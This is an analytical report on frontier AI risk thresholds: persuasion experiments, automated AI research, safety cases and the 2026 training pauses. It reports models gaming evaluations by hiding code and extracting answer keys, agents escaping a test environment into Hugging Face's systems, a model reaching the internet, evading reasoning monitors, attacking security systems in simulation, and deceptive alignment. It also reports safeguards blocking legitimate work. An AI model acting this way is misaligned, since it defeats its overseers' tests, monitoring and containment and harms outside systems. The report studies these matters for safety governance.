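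### Changing a person's mind and changing a model's

Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 report contains one of the larger experiments on people. Each of the 8,913 participants discussed three topics from a list of nine that included nuclear energy and a ban on disposable plastic. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after talking to a model for more than five turns. The model posed as a helpful assistant but had instructions to move them towards the opposite view.

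The lab counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, so a change from 3 to 4 was enough. It then ran a similar experiment in which the person was replaced by another AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Five of the models show how much the two tests can differ:

| Model doing the persuading | Success with people | Success with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
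| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The lab acknowledges that models are easier to persuade than people, but hopes to correct for the difference and use models as stand-ins for people. GPT-4o was the second least persuasive of the nine models tested on people, but the second most persuasive of the ten tested on o4-mini. This suggests that a simple correction won't be enough, because the ranking of the models changes as well as the size of the effect.

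The lab describes no control group for the test on people, which is a weakness because some people would give a different number the second time whatever they had talked about. About 28% of those who talked to Qwen moved away from the view it was promoting, compared with about 15% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Subtracting these percentages from the success rates gives a net effect of about 13 points for Qwen and 48 for Claude, a much clearer difference than in the success rates alone.

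### Models against expert persuaders

Persuasion results are easier to interpret when a study includes a control group and human persuaders for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

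The human side included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
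| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results. But the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before replying, as the debaters did.

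The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion across groups. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. How much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false.

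This makes the distinction between persuasion and manipulation harder to apply. People may respond the same way to a large number of relevant facts as to a large number of errors, even though only the model that supplies facts looks like a rational persuader.

### From opinions to behaviour

People can move a slider on a screen without intending to act on their answer, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

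The effects on opinions had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

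A single conversation with these models therefore seems unlikely to change most people's views permanently. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. The sums were small, so the donation result is weak evidence about how people would vote or handle their savings.

### Do manipulative tactics work?

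Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative behaviour makes a model more effective. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer the riskier of two funds. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it the same goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

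An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the instructions asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. The two versions often had similar effects on people. Both did better than the cards at changing opinions on policy and getting people to agree to sign a petition, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, slightly less likely to end with the person agreeing. These are correlations, and the model may have used such appeals when it was already failing to persuade.

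Counting tactics can't replace measuring effects, but it is still needed because a large change of opinion doesn't show whether the model achieved it fairly.

The model's effects also varied by topic and country. They were largest on investment decisions and smallest on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google DeepMind's critical level refers to "high stakes contexts", so a developer applying it would need to test several such contexts in more than one country.

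### A yellow line that most models have crossed

Shanghai AI Lab sets its yellow line for persuasion at a 60% success rate, and reported in July 2025 that most models had crossed it. In tests on people, only Claude 4 Sonnet did. The result for the other models came from tests of whether they could persuade o4-mini, where eight of ten models crossed the line in the attitude-change experiment. The lab proposed the line in the same report as the results, so the line could not have been used to track these models as they approached it.

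In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab tested ten newer models, this time using only other models as the targets of persuasion. The ten models' success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8% for reversing attitudes and from 65.3% to 94.4% for changing votes. All ten crossed the line in both tests, and two scored so close to 100% on the first that it could barely measure any improvement in a successor.

The early warning line no longer works as a warning in these tests because every new model is over it. The lab describes the red line as severe or autonomous mass manipulation, and accepts that single-session tests can't assess that. The early warning line could still serve as a minimum standard, requiring every developer to review its model and restrict risky uses. It might also still distinguish between models if the lab tested them on people again.

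The February report also presents a method for making AI models harder to persuade, which cut their average change of opinion by up to 62.36%. The lab trained two Qwen models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people resist persuasion, and then rewarded them for holding their position. The smaller model showed the larger reduction. The lab's results against eight persuaders average out to a cut of about 60%, slightly less than its headline figure. The method could be valuable where AI agents negotiate with or supervise one another, but it does not protect a person talking to a persuasive chatbot.

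A more useful alert threshold would measure something current models can't yet do. For example, a developer could start closer testing when a model's effect on people is still above 5 points three months after a week of daily conversations. These numbers are invented, but such a test would measure lasting influence, which is much closer to the feared harm than a one-point change at the end of a chat.

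### Candidate red lines

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines at a closed meeting in London, part of the Athens Roundtable conference. The Future Society, a nonprofit, organised the discussion. Its report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists ideas that gained notable support but not full consensus. The options below include several of these ideas.

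| Basis for the line | What a developer would forbid | Measurement needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Persuasion beyond the best humans | Randomised conversations, expert human rivals and a follow-up months later | Includes honest persuasion |
| Reach | Shifting the beliefs of a large share of the population | Lasting effect per conversation, and the number of conversations | Real numbers exist only after release |
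| Covert means | Secretly serving the provider or deployer instead of the user | Matched questions where that party does and doesn't have an interest; audits of training and instructions | A hidden bias may appear only in rare cases |
| Protected groups | Encouraging self-harm, particularly among children and the elderly | Simulated conversations, expert review and monitoring of real use | Nobody can ethically run the real experiment |
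| Elections | Covertly favouring a party or candidate | The same questions from supporters of each side; monitoring for organised campaigns | People disagree about what neutral answers look like |

Setting a red line by the size of a model's persuasive effect has already proved difficult. The participants discussed banning "superhuman persuasion" achieved through psychological profiling or behavioural targeting. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were already more persuasive than their human experts in text conversations, but they achieved this under instructions to provide information. A ban that applied only to profiling would miss that method, while a ban based on the effect alone could stop a model from explaining vaccines persuasively.

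A model's reach can matter more than its persuasive skill. In the pensions example, suppose one side leads by 300,000 votes. Each person who switches sides reduces the lead by two, so 150,000 people would have to switch to erase it. If 2 in 100 conversations change someone's vote, that would take 7.5 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, the median in the policy experiments, people would have to spend 1.75 million hours talking about pensions. An outside campaign would struggle to get that much attention, but the maker of a popular chatbot may already have it. A red line based on reach should therefore cover the developer's own products as well as misuse by customers.

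For protected groups, manipulative behaviour is easier to recognise than its effects, so a red line could simply forbid the behaviour. However, Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with real people, so a simulation may correctly detect the behaviour but misjudge how often it occurs.

Participants in London disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation and how to prove that a system had caused psychological harm. Several feared that waiting for the measurable evidence companies ask for would mean never acting on harms that develop slowly. Others supported uplift studies, which would compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people working alone with AI working alone. Neither they nor Akbulut and colleagues tested a human campaigner using AI during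 the conversation, although that is a likely form of misuse.

Covert loyalty is probably the best candidate for a firm red line. The Future Society reports that participants saw it as a key feature separating unacceptable persuasion from the ordinary kind. A developer would have to search for it but wouldn't have to prove that it had changed anyone's vote, and banning it would hardly affect honest users. Effect size and reach seem better suited to alert thresholds, since both matter a great deal but neither shows on its own that a model has done something wrong.

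## Autonomous AI research and development

A model that does AI research could contribute to a catastrophe even if only its developer uses it. Suppose the developer sets thousands of copies to work on the model's successor. The successor arrives sooner and is better at research, so the model after that arrives sooner still. Hacking or biology skills that the last round of tests didn't find could then appear within weeks. Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because faster AI research could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly.

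Safeguards, laboratory trials and outside reviews wouldn't speed up to match faster AI progress. In the earlier safety margin calculation, a doubling time of two months instead of four would lower the alert threshold from about 11 hours to under 5.

A model that can automate AI research could also weaken the checks on itself. Anthropic expects that such systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be good at manipulating evidence. A safety team would then depend partly on the work of the system it was assessing. Theft would also be more dangerous, because Google DeepMind warns that a thief with enough computing power could use a fully automated researcher to quickly reach abilities far beyond the other critical levels in its framework.

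### Ability, acceleration and control

Thresholds for automated research mix three things that need different evidence. A laboratory test can show whether a model can do research tasks. Only a developer's record over many months can show whether AI progress has accelerated. Whether people are losing control depends on how the model behaves and how well they can follow and correct its work.

A model's research ability, the pace of AI progress, and human control over the research can each change without the others. A model might pass every research test without speeding up progress, because the company has too few chips to run its experiments. The pace of progress might double while people still choose every experiment and use models only as fast assistants. People could also lose control without any speedup, for example if nobody carefully reviews the code a model writes to train its successor.

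When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it tried to assess separately whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first of OpenAI's proposed industry-wide limits on superintelligence concerns control and would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

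### What the thresholds require

| Framework | Ability to do research | Acceleration of progress | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to accelerate further | A separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings |
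| OpenAI, version 2 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: an agent better than human research scientists | Critical: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No threshold; some related abilities are Research Categories |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Automation level: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Acceleration level: has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |

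Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical threshold each have an ability test and an acceleration test, and meeting either test is enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI's acceleration test requires a much larger speedup, so a developer whose rate of progress had tripled would meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially" without putting a number on it, so its staff could argue either way about whether a tripling qualifies.

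Google DeepMind used to treat misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as a separate domain. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* combines it with machine learning research and suggests that the two have similar threat models and need similar mitigations, which is presumably why they were combined. This makes practical sense, because both dangers can come from models working inside the company, and the same monitoring helps with both. But a model could speed up research enormously without evading oversight, or evade oversight while being a poor researcher, so Google DeepMind would need to report the levels separately for anyone to know which problem it had.

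#### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Anthropic has reworded its threshold several times. In March 2025, it separated the ability to automate entry-level research from a dramatic acceleration in progress. The February 2026 version referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress.

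Progress in this sense multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer that had doubled its rate of progress would achieve about that much in one year. An 18-fold gain in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, even though 18 is twice 9.

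In July 2026, Anthropic addressed a case in which a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools make up the difference and the rate stays constant. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, even though AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been. This rule makes the threshold easier to check, because a developer can compare this year's progress with earlier years' but can't observe what it would have been without AI.

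However, a developer in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and progress could jump when the shortage ended. A lower threshold based on how much the developer depends on AI would give some warning. Anthropic accepts that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, and acknowledges that the current one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

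### Why faster coding may not double research speed

A hypothetical research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend three weeks writing code, four waiting for experiments to run on the available chips, and three deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would still take seven weeks.

| Change | Coding | Experiments | Judgement | Total weeks | Research speed |
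|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Coding takes half the time | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 8.5 | 1.18 |
| The same, with an extra week checking the model's code | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 9.5 | 1.05 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Coding is ten times faster, and AI halves the time for everything else | 0.3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.63 |

Doubling the coding speed makes research only 18% faster, and even instant coding wouldn't double its speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is:

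1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

The last row shows how research could still accelerate sharply. A model that picks better experiments reduces the number that have to run, which saves computing power and time. A model that helps interpret the results saves some of the researchers' time. Developers should therefore watch for AI moving from coding into choosing experiments and interpreting results, since that would matter more than a further rise in coding speed.

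Human attention already seems to be a bottleneck at Anthropic. Its AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If an agent spends eight hours of a ten-hour session waiting, doubling its working speed saves only one hour. But the waiting doesn't necessarily slow the company down, because one employee can direct several agents at once. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees.

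Even a true doubling of research speed might not double progress. If researchers run the most promising experiments first, they may learn less from the additional ones.

### What the indicators measure

#### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It is probably the best-known measure of how well AI systems work on their own. In 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, as Shanghai AI Lab notes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of about four months.

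A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's was either about 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring. METR (2026) reports that in one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes that the prompts in its test setup can also affect how often a model cheats.

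When a model cheats on a research evaluation, the cheating is itself important evidence. A model that gets the right number by finding the answer key hasn't done any research, so it may accelerate progress less than its score suggests. Cheating also makes oversight harder, because people have to check how the model got every result.

A time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Programs can grade most coding tasks automatically, but much of research involves problems that are harder to grade.

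#### Research engineering and open-ended research

Research engineering tests are closer to the work that the thresholds describe. One of METR's five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. To do well, a model must design experiments and improve real training code. But the competition provides a clear goal and a numerical measure of whether each change helped, which a researcher choosing a new direction doesn't have. METR had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 and called its evaluation preliminary. It did not try to establish whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

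In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, including some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's employees are good judges of evaluation design because they do it for a living, but a small group of experts may share the same tastes.

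These results are evidence against full automation, but they don't rule out acceleration, since people can supply the judgement while models do the coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also tested only public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and a developer may be using a stronger one internally.

#### Code and hours worked

The share of code that models write is a popular measure, probably because it is easy to count. It can rise from 50% to 90% because people have stopped writing code that models can write, or because models produce a lot of extra code that adds little, so a developer can't infer much about the speed of research from the increase. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it will stop being useful just as further automation becomes most important.

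Hours worked have no such ceiling. In March 2026, the combined working hours of Anthropic's agents overtook those of its human staff. But an agent may produce much more or much less in an hour than a person does, and the total includes hours agents spend on bad ideas. Counting only what agents produce would also miss the time people spend supervising them. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

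#### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index tries to measure who is in charge of the company's AI research and development. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of this work. Anthropic put the figure for February at under 1%.

Work that AI "leads" may still be supervised by humans. The index also measures the share of work, and a quarter of the work could contribute much less than a quarter of the progress if people kept the most important decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Ratings that overestimate the models' contribution would inflate the index, so outsiders should check a sample by hand.

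Despite these faults, the index could be a good early warning indicator. It can rise before progress accelerates, and it reflects how much responsibility the company hands to AI systems as well as how much code they write.

#### Staff surveys

Some Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls in October 2026 that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Employees enthusiastic about the model may be more likely to answer, and they may be thinking of the tasks where it helps most.

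Their estimates could still be consistent with a much smaller effect on progress. By the formula above, if models made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be about twice as fast. Surveys would be more useful if they covered how people spend their time and which parts of the work still hold them up.

### Shanghai's "uncontrolled AI R&D"

Shanghai AI Lab reported in July 2025 that none of the models it tested had crossed its yellow line for "uncontrolled AI R&D". Its experiment was about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to pursue the goal its developers gave it but secretly pursues another. Despite the category's name, the experiment did not test whether models could do AI research by themselves.

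Deceptive alignment would be very dangerous in a model that does AI research, but a model can have either deceptive tendencies or research ability without the other. The green result therefore gave no information about whether any model could automate research or had accelerated it.

In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab kept deceptive alignment in this category and added *misevolution*, a gradual change in how an agent behaves as it accumulates memories and builds its own tools. For example, an agent might learn an unsafe shortcut from past successes and keep using it, or create a malicious tool and reuse it later. The lab also observed agents that could change their own behaviour after reading posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

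The agents reused unsafe tools and exploited flaws in how their work was scored, both at rates the lab calls non-negligible. Safety reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection. Interacting on Moltbook didn't seem to make the agents less safe.

These findings about control are useful, especially because a developer that automates research will probably let agents keep memories and write tools. But they don't measure research ability or the speed of progress. The lab's results also don't show a trend for the whole category, since a change between the two reports could come from the new tests. Comparing frameworks requires checking the experiment behind each heading, because two developers may use similar headings for tests of different dangers.

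### Has progress doubled?

For most of 2026, developers reported rapidly growing automation without finding that AI had doubled the rate of progress. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the first of its two thresholds for AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

METR published an investigation of Anthropic on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, it examined information about training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, METR estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence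 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that share applies to the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Most of AI's contribution came from models assisting people rather than working autonomously.

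Anthropic's definition has several parts, and METR's evidence is stronger for some than for others:

| What Anthropic's acceleration test requires | Evidence from METR | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI | About 2 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Cannot rule it out |
| The new rate is also double the fastest the company has seen over at least three model generations without such help | The comparison period may have been unusually slow | Unclear |
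| Automation is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling | About 80% of the acceleration | Probably met |
| The trend is likely to bring even greater acceleration | No bottleneck found that would prevent it | Probably met |

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the company's policy and her colleagues' report. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and agrees that progress has roughly doubled. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear when the data include models that Anthropic uses internally, which outsiders can't test.

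#### Reasons for doubt

METR acknowledges that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. The weak results on judgement that METR published two weeks later make this a serious concern. If models are improving much faster at coding than at choosing research directions, an index dominated by coding could show a doubling even if AI progress as a whole had accelerated less.

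In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that real work is much messier. In OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI, the length of the real tasks that models completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

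This is good evidence that models can't yet work alone for as long as some people expected. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because METR studied a different company and found that most of the help came from models assisting people. Models could make those people much faster even if they can't handle much longer tasks alone. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparably detailed data.

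Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would show rival developers how to go faster. That concern is legitimate, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about one of the most important thresholds in the industry.

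As of December 2026, it is no longer safe to assume that AI hasn't doubled the rate of progress at any developer. The best estimate for Anthropic is close to double, but the true figure could be well above or below that. This uncertainty would probably have been enough to count the threshold as passed under the precautionary rule in the company's 2025 policy. Version 3.4 leaves Anthropic to decide whether the threshold has been met, and McCandlish promised in November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands.

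## What happens when a line is approached or crossed

If Anthropic decides it has crossed its threshold for automated research, its policy won't normally require it to stop. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development work, examine its models' behaviour more systematically and get better at attacking its own safeguards. At least one outside expert would review the resulting Risk Report.

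Most frameworks likewise treat a halt as a last resort. The possible responses, from weakest to strongest, lower different risks:

| Response | Risk it mainly lowers | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Closer testing | Misjudging how dangerous the model is | Results that settle which side of the line the model is on |
| Deployment safeguards | Misuse by customers | Skilled testers rarely get dangerous help, and the developer quickly fixes the methods that succeed |
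| Protection of model weights | Theft | Outside audits and staged break-ins |
| Restricted access | Misuse of the most dangerous functions | Vetting that keeps impostors out; little abuse by approved users |
| Withheld release | All misuse by customers | Confirmation that nobody outside can use the model |
| Halted training | New abilities, and accidents during training | Confirmation that the runs have stopped |

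Closer testing helps the developer choose among the other responses, though it doesn't make a model safer. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to check a model against the next threshold while it upgraded the safeguards for the threshold the model had just passed.

OpenAI's deployment safeguards combine trained refusals, automatic filters and later investigation of suspicious activity. In OpenAI's tests of whether the models could be talked out of their restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 requests would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore needs the filters and investigations to catch people who keep trying.

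Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing model weights. The company expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees for security work. The standard didn't cover governments that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources. A lack of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, since a skilled thief may leave no trace.

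Restricting access lets defenders use abilities that would be dangerous if released to everyone. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Its other safeguards may mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

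A developer needs less evidence to withhold a release or halt training than to proceed with safeguards, because stopping removes an opportunity for harm. But an unreleased model can still be stolen or misbehave inside the company, and halting training doesn't reduce the risk from models already in use.

### Safety cases and the remaining risk

A developer that adds safeguards and continues has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can do so with a safety case, a type of argument that safety-critical industries have historically used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case has to compare the remaining risk with a risk tolerance.

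A safety case has a main claim, broken into smaller claims that are each supported by evidence. In the invented ransomware example from the section on cyber offence, gangs shut down two hospitals a year without the model and nine with it. Suppose the tolerance is three a year. If the safeguards deny all help to a share *s* of the gangs, the expected number of successful attacks is 9 − 7*s*, so the safeguards must deny help to at least 86% of the gangs.

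| Invented case | Successful attacks a year | Within the tolerance of three? |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 9 | No |
| Safeguards stop 95% of gangs | 2.35 | Yes |
| A third of gangs eventually get past the safeguards | 4.33 | No |
| Safeguards stop 95% of gangs, but there is a 20% chance that every gang gets stolen weights | 3.68 | No |

A developer that put its refusal rate for single requests into this formula would underestimate the risk, because *s* is the share of gangs that never get through. The last row shows that good filters can't make up for poor security, so the safety case also needs evidence about theft.

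OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines extend the idea to training. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI accepts that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that nobody planned for.

Anthropic's "strong argument" for safety is a similar idea. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that a company can always find an argument that convinces itself if the decision matters enough. That is a serious weakness when the same company writes and judges the case. Fixing a tolerance in advance reduces the problem somewhat, since the company would have to defend particular numbers to get from 4.33 to under 3.

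### Harm before release

A safety case finished in time for public launch comes too late for some risks. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as the weights exist, employees may use the model for months before customers do, and a test can cause harm if the model acts outside the test environment.

The last of these happened in July 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and got into Hugging Face's production systems. The model was unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so a check at public release could not have prevented the breach.

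Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had adequate protections but hadn't applied them where they were needed. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was employees' use of frontier models and the largest training runs, and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

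OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

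There is some evidence that this works. OpenAI replayed its record of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is fairly weak evidence, because the engineers already knew what kind of incident they had to catch. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

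The monitors may do worse against a model that is trying to evade them. They rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

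Internal use can expose problems too. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests hadn't captured. OpenAI withdrew employees' access, built new tests and monitoring based on the failures, and then restored limited access. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The failures suggest that an internal review will also miss some problems, so it makes sense to give a new model to a few employees first.

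### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. Some of these decisions were based on thresholds written in advance, and others were judgements made after something had gone wrong.

| Date | Decision | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Written threshold: it couldn't rule out Critical | Work resumed as it met the requirements |
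| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer | Mainly judgement after the Hugging Face incident; early evidence about Astra added to the concern | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| By 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Apparently judgement, since its policy has no cyber threshold | The training pause lasted several weeks |
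| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra with limits on its cyber functions | Written threshold: Astra met Critical | Access for defenders was to expand |
| About 20 September | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models | Judgement after a model reached the internet | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement about internal test results | OpenAI was still citing it as a model held back on 18 November |

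Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion about Astra one night and announced it, along with the first restrictions, the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. Because the threshold was already written down, managers didn't first have to agree that a highly capable hacking model called for a response.

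OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals, limited access to advanced functions and added monitoring for unauthorised actions. It then judged that it had minimised the risk enough to meet the framework's requirement for release. One test placed models in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing an assigned task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but it covers only one version of one model, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

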